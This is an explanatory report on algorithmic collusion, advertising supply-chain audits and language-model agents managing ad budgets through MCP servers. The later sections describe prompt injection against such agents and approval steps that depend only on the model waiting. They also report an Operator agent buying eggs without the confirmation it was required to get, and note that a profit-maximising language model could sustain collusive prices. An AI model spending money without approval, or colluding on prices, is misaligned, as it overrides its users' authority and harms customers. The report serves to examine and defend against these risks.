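- Could a generator gain by breaking ranks today, but end up worse off once the others respond?

Two of the markets gave results consistent with tacit collusion on all three tests. The other market's results were not consistent with it on any of them, although its prices were also high. Those prices were probably high because limited transmission lines gave some generators a captive market, so they could charge more without cooperating.

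The result for memory and patience is less clear than the overall verdict. Removing them ended the punishments in the two suspicious markets but did not consistently lower prices, so at least part of the overcharging there must have come from the same shortage of transmission capacity. A regulator can use the tests to detect punishment, but not to measure how much it costs customers.

Tests for deliberate punishment would miss some harmful behaviour in ad auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders, for example, cannot deliberately punish rivals because they store no information about them. A publisher that wants to protect its revenue should care about low bids whatever the cause, but it needs to know the cause to choose a remedy.

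### Learners that cannot collude

In June 2026, Nisan and Zerah proved that a broad class of learning algorithms cannot sustain high prices in a market like Calvano's. The proof covers any algorithm that learns to avoid choices that have nearly always been worse than some alternative.

Suppose that in 990 of the last 1,000 rounds a price of 1.50 would have earned a seller more than a price of 1.90. The price of 1.90 is then "empirically dominated", and an algorithm with this property will almost never charge it. In general, choice a is dominated by choice a′ after t rounds if

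(number of rounds in which a did at least as well as a′) ≤ δt,

where δ (delta) is a small fraction, 1% in this example. Nisan and Zerah call an algorithm "domination-avoiding" if the share of rounds in which it makes such choices can be kept as low as one likes by taking δ small enough.

When every seller uses such an algorithm, sellers stop charging the highest prices first. The next-highest prices then become bad choices too, because they made sense only against a rival charging even more. This continues until prices are almost always within two steps of the competitive level, where a step is the largest gap between neighbouring allowed prices.

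The proof covers two identical sellers whose costs and customers don't change. The sellers choose prices from a finite list and play the same game forever, and both must use domination-avoiding algorithms. The result describes the long run and sets no limit on how long prices take to become competitive.

Many standard algorithms qualify, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts towards whatever has earned most. They still qualify if their memory is limited. A popular weaker guarantee, no external regret, is not enough, because it means only that the algorithm does about as well as if it had charged the best single price throughout. Nisan and Zerah construct a case in which two sellers usually charge a high price and occasionally both charge a far higher one at the same time. Neither would have earned more by charging any single fixed price, so both satisfy the guarantee while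 overcharging.

The theorem does not apply to Calvano's algorithms because they take future profit into account. A price cut might raise immediate profit in nearly every round, but if it sets off a price war, an algorithm that values future profit can learn not to make it. A domination-avoiding algorithm cannot hold back in this way. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since a sufficiently clever agent will not be domination-avoiding. A language model instructed to maximise long-term profit is an obvious candidate for such an agent.

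The general version of the theorem applies to any finite game, but it does not guarantee competitive bids in every auction. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's second-price auction, a bid of 0.05 always earns less than a bid of 0.95, so domination-avoiding bidders drop it. A bid of 0.10 then becomes the worst choice, and so on until only 0.95 is left. In their first-price auction, no bid is always worse than another. Against a rival that bids 0.95, only a bid of 0.95 earns anything. Against a rival that bids 0.05, a bid of 0.95 earns just 0.05, and every other bid earns more. Elimination therefore never starts, and the theorem does not rule out low bids. The theorem also assumes that one round does not affect the payoffs in the next, which is not true for a bidder with a budget.

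### Agencies that bid for rivals

An agency with several clients in the same market can lower what they pay without any learning. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) gives an example in which three advertisers bid $4, $3 and $1 for one slot in a second-price auction. If they use separate agencies, the top bidder wins and pays $3. If the top two share an agency, it can hold back the $3 bid, which would have lost anyway, and the top bidder pays $1.

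A simpler method is to divide up the keywords. Advertisers often bid on each other's brand names, which raises everyone's costs, and they might all save money by bidding only on their own. A shared agency can arrange this by itself.

Rivals who agree directly to limit their bidding against each other risk an antitrust case. The US Federal Trade Commission pursued 1-800 Contacts, an online seller of contact lenses, over agreements with at least 14 competitors that restricted bidding on brand names. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2021, so even explicit agreements of this kind are not always illegal. Decarolis and Rovigatti explain that an agency that coordinates its clients' bids on its own initiative would normally break no US or EU competition law. The arrangement might be illegal if the advertisers had hired the agency to coordinate their prices.

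To measure the effect on real auctions, Decarolis and Rovigatti linked the 6,000 largest online advertisers in the United States to their agencies and to data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. Agencies were involved in about 75% of the ad slots sold, and most belonged to one of seven large networks. Between 2014 and 2017, the four largest networks handled about 70% of search volume.

Simply comparing concentrated and unconcentrated markets could mislead, because a keyword's popularity might affect both its price and the choice of agency. The economists therefore studied the changes in concentration that followed 21 acquisitions and 2 divestments of agencies. When one network buys another's agency, concentration changes in many keyword markets at once, and no single market is important enough to have caused the deal.

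The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. In markets affected by a merger, the index rose by an average of 245 points, about as much as if agencies with shares of 10% and 12% had combined. An increase of that size reduced Google's revenue by an estimated 11.3%. The decline came from lower prices per click, with no matching fall in the number of keywords or searches.

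This is the best evidence that shared agencies reduce prices in live ad auctions, but it does not show how they do it. The data contain the average price for each keyword, not the individual bids. Agencies might have held back bids for rival clients or divided up keywords, but a larger network might also have better software or more bargaining power with Google. The estimate also covers only the short run and leaves out Google's possible responses, such as higher minimum prices and fewer ad slots.

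Theory supports the idea that coordination pays. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta showed in a 2020 model that search ad auctions are vulnerable to an agency that bids for competing clients. Removing one bidder from these auctions typically leads the others to lower their bids, so a little coordination can affect every position on the page.

In *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to automated bidders with return targets. In their scheme, only the client that values a slot most bids for it. They prove that for a common family of bidding algorithms, the clients' total long-run value is at least as high as when they bid independently.

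The scheme can also make return targets easier to meet if the clients are strong enough compared with outside bidders. For example, if four clients and one outsider all have values or bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, each client gains at least 0.04 per auction on average after paying for its ads. If the outsiders are too strong, some bidding algorithms do worse under the scheme than on their own.

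A platform can protect its revenue by offering advertisers its own bidding tool. Decarolis warned in an article from the American Economic Association that platforms could use such tools to bypass agencies and "keep their monopoly power". An advertiser might have to choose between an agency that saves money partly by weakening competition and a bidding tool whose owner earns more when prices rise. Google's tool serves far more rival advertisers than any agency does, but Google has little reason to let them all pay less. Even when Google's Bernanke program held back a customer's bid, Google put the savings towards winning other auctions.

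### Shared software in Australia's electricity market

The most direct evidence that shared bidding software can weaken competition comes from large batteries in Australia. Their owners buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, in auctions that clear every five minutes. Most owners use outside software to calculate and submit their offers. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) identified the software behind 42 batteries and found that two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two thirds of their capacity. The paper notes that very similar software is common in ad auctions.

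Batteries with the same software tend to change their offers at the same time. In July 2025, the market operator began publishing more information about how much energy the batteries held. The correlation in the timing of changes then rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for batteries in the same region with the same software. It stayed close to zero for those with different software. The extra information made these sellers' timing more alike, whereas in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auction extra information made buyers compete harder.

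Two copies of a program will react alike to the same news even if each serves only its owner, so bids that move together don't prove collusion. Two shoe shops' bids, for example, will both rise before Christmas. Eschenbaum therefore looked for cases where a battery's bids gave up profit when earning it would have reduced the profits of other batteries on the same software.

The method uses the public record of every offer. Eschenbaum took a battery that had priced some of its energy just too high to sell, lowered that price, and recalculated the auction to see what everyone would have earned. An owner that cares only about its own profit should not leave money on the table in this way. One whose software also protects its other customers might, if

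owner's gain + λ × (change in profit for other owners on the same software) ≤ 0.

Here λ is the weight on the other owners' profits. Suppose that selling more would earn a battery's owner an extra $100, but would lower the market price and cost other owners on the same software $125. Refusing the $100 makes no sense if λ is 0, and starts to make sense only when λ reaches 0.8, where the weighted loss to the other owners (0.8 × $125) equals the $100 gain.

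Eschenbaum tested about 49,000 such changes, all from the evening peak. For both products, the best estimate of λ was between 0.75 and 1 when the software controlled roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market level. Below 30% there was no sign of the effect, and above 70% there were too few separate owners to test for it. The estimated cost to consumers was about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year.

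The paper also tests other explanations. Any battery loses money when the market price falls, so the apparent concern for other owners might have been a coincidence. Eschenbaum drew up 500 comparison groups of batteries that used different software but had similar capacity, and none explained the offers as well as the real group. The pattern was also strongest in offers submitted within 15 minutes of the auction, when the owners' forecasts were most accurate, so hindsight is an unlikely cause. Hidden costs are harder to rule out completely, because an extra cost of $8 per megawatt-hour could explain the result in the weakest of the eight ranges Eschenbaum examined.

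The test infers behaviour from offers, so it does not show what the software's code does or whether anyone designed it to protect other customers. It also concerns sellers in a market with few batteries, whereas an ad auction may attract many buyers. But it shows why counting separate advertisers can overstate competition. Other firms would have borne 83% of the losses that the batteries avoided causing, and an ordinary study of ownership would treat those firms as independent competitors.

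An ad exchange could run a similar test on its own auctions. It holds the bids and usually knows which agency or demand-side platform sent them, so it could calculate who would have gained and lost if a losing bid had been higher. It would be harder to estimate what each slot was worth to the advertiser and how much budget the advertiser had left. Without those figures, an honest bidder saving its budget for the afternoon would look much like one holding back to protect another client. Eschenbaum's study relied on offers that Australia publishes, but ad platforms keep their bids private.

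## Audits that traced advertisers' money

An advertiser that wants to know where its money went has to collect records from every company that handled it. On the open web, the buyer's demand-side platform and the publisher's supply-side platform each log the same purchase, and an auditor can compare the two entries. The first large audit of this kind, in Britain in 2020, matched only 12% of the impressions it examined. Later audits matched a much larger share, but they have mostly left out search and social media, where one company holds all the records.

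### Fifteen advertisers and nearly 300 supply chains

The British study came from ISBA (2020), a trade body for advertisers, which wanted to know how much of its members' spending reached publishers. The accounting firm PwC carried it out for 15 large advertisers, including Tesco, Unilever and HSBC. The advertisers paid a flat fee, but the work cost many times that amount.

PwC collected buying data from the advertisers, their agencies and five demand-side platforms, and selling data from 12 well-known publishers and the six supply-side platforms that sold their space. It then looked for the same impression in both sets of logs to compare what the advertiser paid with what the publisher received.

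Advertisers and publishers were keen to share their data, but the companies between them were often unsure whose permission they needed. A supply-side platform might need a demand-side platform's consent before releasing data, and a single data set could require approval from up to four parties. PwC needed more than a year to get the data.

The logs were also hard to compare. Some companies kept a record of every impression, while others kept only totals. They wrote dates in different formats and had different names for revenue. One log gave prices to the nearest penny and another to 19 decimal places. PwC matched 31 million of the 267 million impressions that the advertisers bought from these publishers between January and March 2020. The table shows where the money spent on the matched impressions went, on average.

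| Recipient | Share of each £100 |
|---|---|
| Publisher | £51 |
| Agency | £7 |
| Demand-side platform | £8 |
| Buyer's other technology, such as ad servers and data | £10 |
| Supply-side platform | £8 |
| Seller's other technology | £1 |
| Unknown | £15 |

The unknown £15 arose because the price in the demand-side platform's log often differed from the revenue in the supply-side platform's log for the same impression. PwC could not tell whether the gap came from hidden fees, currency conversion, reselling between technology companies or price adjustments after the auction. Some of it may also have come from PwC's own estimates where data was missing. The unknown share ranged from nothing to 86% across supply chains, with most between 2% and 23%.

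These averages give every supply chain equal weight, so a chain that carried a few thousand impressions counts as much as one that carried millions. The share that reached each publisher ranged from 49% to 67%, and the simple average of the 12 publishers' figures is 58%, not 51%.

The study also traced very few of the impressions the advertisers had bought. Only 19% went to the participating publishers, and PwC matched 12% of those, or just over 2% of the total. Each advertiser's ads appeared on an average of more than 40,000 websites, most of them less reputable than the ones in the study. PwC presumed that the results on those sites would be at least as bad.

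Most of the press coverage concerned the missing 15%. Sam Tomlinson, who led the work, argued in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the difficulty of getting usable data mattered more. Publishers rarely used their contractual right to audit supply-side platforms, even though the fees in the logs averaged about 14% of publisher revenue, compared with about 12% in the contracts. Later corrections to the bills might have removed that difference, but publishers that never checked would not know.

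### The 2023 repeat

When PwC repeated the exercise, it matched 58% of impressions, and the unknown share of spending fell to 3%. According to ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study*, the work took nine months, half as long as before. ISBA credited more standardised data and an audit toolkit that the industry introduced in February 2022.

The unknown share fell as the records improved, which suggests that poor records had caused much of the original 15%. Intermediaries may also have charged fewer hidden fees once they expected an audit. The two studies had different participants, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the fall.

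Critics complained that the industry still could not match 96% of impressions from end to end, according to Mi3, an Australian trade publication. Their figure differs from the 58% match rate probably because the two have different denominators. The 58% appears to cover only purchases from participating publishers, while the critics counted everything the advertisers bought. By the critics' measure, the match rate had risen from about 2% to 4%.

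### Where an American advertising dollar went

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), ISBA's American counterpart, had similar trouble getting access to data. Its 2023 study covered 21 companies, including Nissan and Walgreens. Another 46 wanted to take part, but Marketing Brew (2023) reports that they could not resolve legal obstacles or get logs from their technology suppliers. Only 52% of the original 67 had contracts giving them direct access to their demand-side platform's data, according to Digital Content Next, a trade group for publishers.

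The 21 companies spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. By the ANA's count, 36 cents of each dollar went to ads that a person had a reasonable chance of seeing on a real website. Another 35 cents went to ads that were off-screen, unmeasurable, shown to bots, or placed on "made-for-advertising" sites. Intermediaries took the remaining 29 cents.

Made-for-advertising sites publish clickbait to carry as many ads as possible. AdExchanger reports that they received 15% of the spending and 21% of the impressions. Those shares imply that an impression there cost about a third less than elsewhere, which helps explain why automated bidders bought so many. A bidder set to find cheap impressions will not avoid these sites unless someone excludes them. The ANA first estimated that advertisers spent $13 billion a year on them, and later reduced the figure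 to about $10 billion.

In its final report, ANA (2023) advised advertisers to replace their lists of 40,000 or more websites with 75 to 100 trusted sellers. It also told them to consider direct contracts with their main technology suppliers, so that access to their own data would not depend on an agency's contract.

The ANA now repeats the measurement every quarter. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) shows that made-for-advertising sites received only about 0.5% of participants' spending in 2025 and 1.1% in early 2026. This is the best evidence that an audit changed how advertisers bought ads, since they could block such sites once they knew how much they were spending there. But companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than most.

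In the second quarter of 2026, 45.1% of spending reached ads that met the ANA's standards, according to the *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) from Fiducia, which runs the system that matches the logs. This is hard to compare with the 36% in the 2023 study, which covered the open web, because connected television made up 41.6% of the spending in the latest benchmark. The share had also fallen back to 36.3% in the last quarter of 2025. It recovered to 43.3% in the next quarter, as the number of advertisers contributing data rose from 35 to 66.

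Some of the spending outside the 45.1% may not have been wasted. The largest loss came from "non-measurable" ads, which verification software could not check, and people may well have seen some of them. But some ads counted as "viewable" probably went unnoticed, because a display ad normally needs only half its area on screen for one second to qualify. The benchmark also leaves out agency fees, so it cannot be compared directly with ISBA's 51%, which takes those fees into account but counts all money that reached publishers, whether or not anyone could see the ads.

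In the first quarter of 2026, the better-performing half of advertisers paid an average of $5.45 per thousand impressions, while the other half paid $7.40. The ANA concluded that seeking quality lowers prices, but the next quarter's audit undermined that conclusion. The better-performing half paid more, at $7.90 against $6.55, although it still paid less for each ad that met the standards.

Access to logs has also improved. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that 21 of 39 participants had full access to their logs in the second quarter of 2025. By early 2026, 66 of the 86 advertisers that had asked for logs had received them with permission to use them in the benchmark. However, the ANA's register of suppliers still lists Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X as "unknown" for providing these logs.

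### Publicis and The Trade Desk

In March 2026 the advertising group Publicis told some of its clients that it could no longer recommend The Trade Desk, one of the largest independent demand-side platforms. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Publicis urges clients to avoid The Trade Desk following audit dispute* reports that Publicis had hired an auditor, FirmDecisions, to check The Trade Desk's bills. The auditor concluded that The Trade Desk had applied its fees more widely than the contract allowed. It also said the company had not provided enough documents to show it billed ads and data at cost, as it had agreed.

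A small change in what a fee applies to can be hard to notice. Suppose a contract allows a 10% fee on ads, and a client buys $100 of ads and $20 of audience data. The fee should be $10, but if the platform charges 10% on both, it collects $12, and the invoice will look normal to anyone who doesn't compare it with the contract. Publicis also complained about fees for tools that The Trade Desk had switched on for clients automatically, according to Campaign Asia's *The Trade Desk says Omnicom audits ‘have not identified any issues’*.

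The Trade Desk denied that it had failed the audit. It said that sharing some of the data the auditor wanted would have breached its confidentiality obligations to customers and partners. It also criticised the choice of FirmDecisions, and said that Omnicom, a rival of Publicis, had found no problems in its own reviews. Omnicom declined to comment.

The confidentiality objection may well have been sincere, because a supplier's prices can be commercially sensitive. But an auditor can't confirm that a platform billed ads at cost without seeing what the platform paid for them, so a client can't check a promise of cost prices if the contract lets the platform withhold its suppliers' invoices.

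Omnicom's reviews do not settle the matter either, because its contract with The Trade Desk may have differed from Publicis's, and a fee allowed under one contract can breach another. Publicis also had its own interests, since its subsidiary Epsilon offers a competing buying platform.

The dispute quickly hurt The Trade Desk's share price, which fell 7.4% one day and 5% the next, a total of about 12%, according to AdNews' *Publicis 'no longer recommends’ Trade Desk* (2026). An agency with many clients could put far more pressure on the company than a single advertiser. MediaPost's *Publicis, The Trade Desk Resolve Months-Long Dispute* (2026) reports that the two sides resolved the dispute in June.

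### Auditing from the outside

Adalytics, a small American research firm, investigates ad platforms without access to their logs. It records which ads appear on web pages, examines the code that delivers them, and uses reports that advertisers share. In June 2023 it published a study of skippable video ads that Google sold for YouTube but also placed on other companies' sites and apps. Google had promised advertisers that the ads would play with sound, before or during a video that someone had chosen to watch. Adalytics found many of them playing silently in small boxes at the edge of a page, and estimated that about 80% of the placements on outside sites broke Google's standards.

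Google replied that the study had used unreliable sampling and indirect methods. It added that most of its video ads ran on YouTube itself and that advertisers could opt out of the partner sites.

Google's objection to the sampling is reasonable. A recording of a muted ad proves that the ad ran that way, but an outsider doesn't know how many ads went unrecorded or whether Google charged for the recorded ones. The evidence that Google broke its standards on some sites is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 80% estimate. Google had the records needed to calculate the true percentage.

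Lawsuits can force companies to hand over records that outside researchers cannot get, as the antitrust cases against Google did. Rijo (2026) argues in *Ad tech's most reliable numbers this week had to be pried out* that courts increasingly provide the scrutiny that advertisers once expected from auditors. But he calls litigation a slow, expensive and partial substitute, since a settlement can end a case without establishing anything.

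### What an auditor needs

A useful audit starts with records of individual purchases, because totals can hide errors that cancel out. Google said its Bernanke program moved money between auctions without changing Google's average margin, so an auditor who checked only the average would have found nothing unusual. A log of every impression covers only the auctions the bidder won. To check whether a shared bidder held back one client's bids to help another, an auditor would also need the losing bids and a record of the auctions the bidder skipped.

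The buyer and seller must also record the same identifier for each purchase. Suppose the buyer's log shows an ad on a news site for 0.40 cents at 2:03:07 p.m., and the seller's log shows two sales in that second, for 0.34 and 0.38 cents. Without a shared identifier, an auditor can't tell which sale matches the purchase, so either 15% or 5% of the money could be missing. The ANA's standards require a shared identifier and an independent system for reconciling the logs.

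The client needs a contractual right to inspect the records before a dispute begins. The ANA wants suppliers to commit to giving continuous access to any advertiser or publisher that asks. If the supplier promises to bill at cost, the contract should also let the client inspect the supplier's own costs. It should also say how long the supplier must keep its logs. If prices are confidential, an independent auditor can examine them and tell the client only whether the bills were right, but the supplier would need its partners' consent in advance.

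The audited company should not choose or pay the auditor. The advertisers paid for ISBA's 2020 study, but other interests can still affect an audit. An agency may own a competing product, and a firm that matches logs benefits when audits find waste.

Audits also need to be repeated, because the software, the fees and the sites selling ad space keep changing. ISBA recommended that publishers audit each supply-side platform at least every other year. That may be enough to check a contract, but an automated bidder can spend a great deal in two years. The ANA's continuous feeds let participants check their results every day. If software also edits the campaigns, the auditor will need a log of those edits to work out why spending changed.

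Even a perfect match between the logs would only show where the money went. An advertiser would still need an experiment such as eBay's to find out whether the ads caused any sales.

### Rights under the Digital Markets Act

Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has given advertisers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", which for advertising are Google, Meta and Amazon. If an advertiser asks, a gatekeeper must report every day, free of charge, the price and fees the advertiser paid for each ad and how it calculated them. It must also report what the publisher received or, if the publisher doesn't agree to share that, a daily average.

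A separate provision entitles advertisers, and anyone they authorise, to the data they need to verify ads independently, including data the platform has not combined into totals. This could overcome the permission problems that delayed PwC. It is less clear whether price information for "each advertisement" means a figure for every impression or for every ad, since one ad might have a million impressions in a day. A daily figure for a whole ad would be too coarse to match against a publisher's log.

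There is little public evidence that advertisers have used these rights for an audit. The rights would not have helped Publicis, because The Trade Desk is not a gatekeeper. The Commission's first fines under the Act, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, concerned app store rules and consent to the use of personal data. That September, it used ordinary competition law to fine Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology.

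The rights are also most useful where a separate publisher can confirm what it received. When Meta sells an ad on Facebook, it is the bidder, the auctioneer and the publisher, so even with complete logs an auditor could compare Meta's records only with other Meta records.

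## Language-model agents with access to ad accounts and payment tools

Automated bidders only set prices, within budgets that people enter. During 2026 the largest ad platforms opened advertisers' accounts to general-purpose language models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which can create campaigns, write the ads and, on some platforms, change the budget. Similar agents can now shop with a customer's money. A person is usually supposed to give approval before the agent spends anything. The platform's software sometimes enforces this, but in other cases the only safeguard is an instruction telling the model to wait for approval.

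Most of the ad platforms use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model discover what another company's software can do and send it requests. The company provides an "MCP server" with a list of tools, such as one that reads last week's spending or creates a campaign, and the model chooses which to use. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X offer official servers, and that Pinterest has announced one.

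### Scripts came first

Outside code has been changing ad accounts for much longer. In 2012 Google began letting advertisers paste short JavaScript programs into their AdWords accounts. These scripts could pause keywords, change bids and raise budgets, and they could run unattended on a schedule. Before running a script, an advertiser could preview it to see a list of the changes it would make.

A bad script can do a lot of damage. If someone means to multiply every bid by 1.1 and types 11, the script will multiply every bid in the account by 11. But its author can read it beforehand, and it does the same thing whenever it gets the same data, so a preview is good evidence of what the live run will do. A language model works out its steps as it goes and may choose different ones the next day, so a successful trial is weaker evidence of what the next run will do.

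### Paused until activated

X launched its server on 24 August 2026 with 23 tools. Thirteen read data or look up targeting options, and ten change the account. According to X's guide, every new campaign and line item (the part of a campaign that holds the budget and schedule) starts paused and spends nothing until someone activates it. X suggests a first test with a paused campaign and a $10 daily budget, which is much safer than placing a live order, as Google's trainee did in 2018.

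X's server creates new campaigns and line items paused and requires a separate request to activate them, but the agent can send both requests, because two of the ten write tools activate campaigns and line items. Whether a person gets to decide between the two requests depends on the AI application and on what the user told the model. Rijo (2026), in *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools*, therefore overstates the protection in describing the pause as keeping the agent's most consequential action behind a deliberate human step. The pause also does not stop an agent from editing a line item that is already running.

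X separates permission to read from permission to write, so an agent without the "ads.write" permission gets an error if it tries to change anything. However, that one permission covers both creating and activating campaigns, so an advertiser can't use it to let an agent draft campaigns but not launch them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requests every permission the server lists unless the user edits a settings file.

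The agent uses its owner's login, so it can reach only the accounts the owner can. The advertiser may also find it hard to tell the agent's changes from the owner's later. None of the original 23 tools retrieves a history of changes.

By late October, X's guide listed 74 tools. Some of the new ones create and manage the tags that record conversions on an advertiser's website. An agent with these tools could change both the ads and how the advertiser counts their results, which would make a mistake in either much harder to notice.

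Meta gave agents write access from the start, in April 2026. Meta's *Ad creation and management* lists tools that create campaigns, ad sets and ads in a paused state, and another that activates them and "starts spending budget". Meta says on the same page that "your AI client asks for confirmation before activation". The AI client is the application the advertiser uses, such as ChatGPT, so Meta is relying on another company's software to request confirmation.

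Meta also offers a stronger control, which lets an advertiser set rules for what agents may do in each account. The rules might, for example, let agents read performance data but block them from changing budgets. Developers can now apply these rules to many accounts at once through Meta's programming interface (Levitan and Patel, 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*). Previously, an agency with 200 clients had to set them by hand for each client.

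The account rules matter because the agent's credentials may not restrict it much. For developers who supply their own access token, Meta's *Get started* calls for one with permission to manage ads as well as read them. An agent could use such a token to edit ads even if the developer only wanted reports.

Meta keeps a usable record of changes to ad accounts. According to Meta's *Ads MCP Server*, agents can retrieve an account's activity log, which mirrors the campaign history that people see in Ads Manager. To find out why an agent raised a budget, an auditor would also need the agent's conversation with the user.

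Agents that read web pages are also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or page that the agent will read. The agent may then use any tool its permissions allow. Meta warns about this in its general guidance for its MCP servers and advises against giving write access to agents that process untrusted material. This advice is sound but hard to follow in advertising, where an agent might reasonably read customer comments or a competitor's website before changing a campaign.

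### Google's read-only server starts writing

Google was more cautious. The server it introduced in October 2025 could only read account data. Version 0.0.6, released on 2 November 2026, added four tools that make changes. One creates assets (the text, images and links that make up ads), and another uploads videos to YouTube. The other two manage labels, which advertisers use to sort their campaigns. Agents still cannot use the server to change budgets, bids, keywords or campaigns.

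Google switched the new write tools on by default and did not announce them. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*, found a week later that Google's guide still called the server strictly read-only. The guide was accurate when Google last updated it, three days before the release. But the guide's installation instructions fetch the latest code, so a company that approved the server because it was read-only could now install a version with write tools. To keep the server read-only, the company has to turn those tools off in a configuration file.

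Adding a label spends no money, so the immediate stakes are small. They may be larger in accounts that also run scripts, which often use labels to select campaigns. If a script doubles the budget of every campaign labelled "holiday", an agent can double a campaign's budget by adding that label.

Each change takes two steps. The tool first shows the proposed change without making it and produces a checksum, a short code calculated from the proposal. It makes the change only after a second step confirms it against that code. This improves on the old script preview because it ties each change to its own trial run. But the checksum confirms only that the change matches the proposal, and the agent may be able to complete both steps without anyone reading the proposal.

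The server's limits apply only to requests made through it. Google uses the same login permission for reading an account and for editing it, so an agent that can run code on the same computer might be able to use the login to change budgets directly. Google also offers a companion tool that helps models write code for editing accounts. An advertiser can prevent such edits by connecting the agent through a user who has read-only access in Google Ads itself. Google Ads also records edits made by outside software in its change history.

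Amazon's server is harder to classify. Rijo describes it as read-only at launch, but MediaPost's *Amazon Ads MCP Server Moves To Open Beta* reports that agents can manage campaigns and adjust account settings. Amazon Ads says one tool builds a complete sponsored-products campaign from a single prompt and leaves it "ready-to-launch", needing only review and approval. This wording doesn't make clear whether Amazon's software blocks the launch until a person approves it or Amazon merely relies on the agent to wait.

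| Platform | What agents can change | Enforced by the platform | Left to the AI application or model | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Campaigns, targeting and ads, including activation | Separate read and write permissions; new items start paused | Asking before activation | No history tool among the original 23 |
| Meta | Campaigns, budgets and ads, including activation | New items start paused; account rules can block edits | Asking before activation | Activity log |
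| Google | Assets, videos and labels | No tools for budgets or bids; trial run before each write | Showing the trial run to a person | Google Ads change history |
| Amazon | Campaigns and account settings | Unclear | Possibly review before launch | Unclear |

On X and Meta, whether software enforces human approval of an agent's actions depends heavily on how each client's account and AI application are set up. Agencies tend to describe this approval step as settled. Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media said on a panel in autumn 2026 that humans should be in the loop for every task. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) accepts that she means it but asks whether the software enforces it.

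Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, recounts that one of Meta's internal agents worked in demonstrations but started hallucinating in real use. Meta's engineers replaced it with a 1,300-line program that follows fixed rules and assigns work to 14 narrower agents. Only one of the seven steps in the new process relies on a language model's reasoning. People still need to make significant edits to about a third of the system's changes.

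### Agents that buy from other agents

An MCP server connects an agent to one platform. The ad industry is also writing standards for deals between a buyer's agent and a seller's. A group of advertising technology companies including Scope3 and Yahoo launched one such standard, the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), in October 2025. AdCP builds on MCP and lets a buyer's agent find out what ad space is available, place an order with a budget and dates, and check on delivery.

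In AdCP as first published, a seller could hold an order until one of its staff approved it. This protects the publisher from unsuitable ads but does little for the advertiser, whose agent has already committed to the purchase. The buyer's agent filled in the order's budget. If a client authorised $5,000 and the agent wrote $50,000, the seller would see a valid order for $50,000. To catch the error, the advertiser would need its own check before its agent sent the order.

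The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has its own set for agents, called AAMP, now at version 3.0. AAMP includes a registry of agents and the companies behind them. The registry helps sellers avoid impostors, but a registered agent can still spend more than its owner allowed.

### Shopping with someone else's card

In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him. Operator was supposed to get confirmation before buying anything, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had fallen short. Meta now expects AI applications to include a similar confirmation step before an ad campaign starts spending.

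Other reports of agents costing people money are less thoroughly documented. Hutchinson mentions an AI tool that generated hundreds of videos at a user's expense and another that made questionable cryptocurrency trades. Both cases are known from social media posts, which show what people are worried about but are poor evidence of how often agents overspend.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses mandates to address the problem. A mandate is a digital record of what the customer has authorised, signed cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. If the customer is present, the agent fills a basket and the customer signs for those items at that price. If the customer will be away, they sign the conditions in advance, and the agent can buy when it finds something that meets them.

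Suppose a customer signs a mandate for size 9 running shoes, for no more than $120, by Friday. If the agent tries to pay $130, the shop or payment company can compare the price with the mandate and refuse. The agent cannot raise the limit without invalidating the signature. In a dispute, everyone has the same evidence of what the customer agreed to.

A mandate covers only what the customer thought to include. An agent could buy the shoes for $119 in a colour the customer dislikes and stay within its authority. If the mandate didn't say how many pairs to buy, the customer and the agent might disagree about the number, much as Google and its advertisers disagreed about what "$100 a day" meant.

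OpenAI's wallet, introduced in November 2026, hides card numbers from the agent, so the agent cannot paste them into a fraudulent website or reveal them in response to a prompt injection. But hiding the number would not have prevented the egg purchase, because the shop was genuine and the payment was valid. Preventing that purchase would have required a spending limit or an approval step that the agent could not skip.

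### Project Vend

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the experiment, which is the best-documented one with an agent and a real budget. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and played the part of the wholesaler. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

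The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The biggest drop came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Claudius embraced "specialty metal items", bought a batch of cubes and sold them at a loss. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost about $15 online. Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

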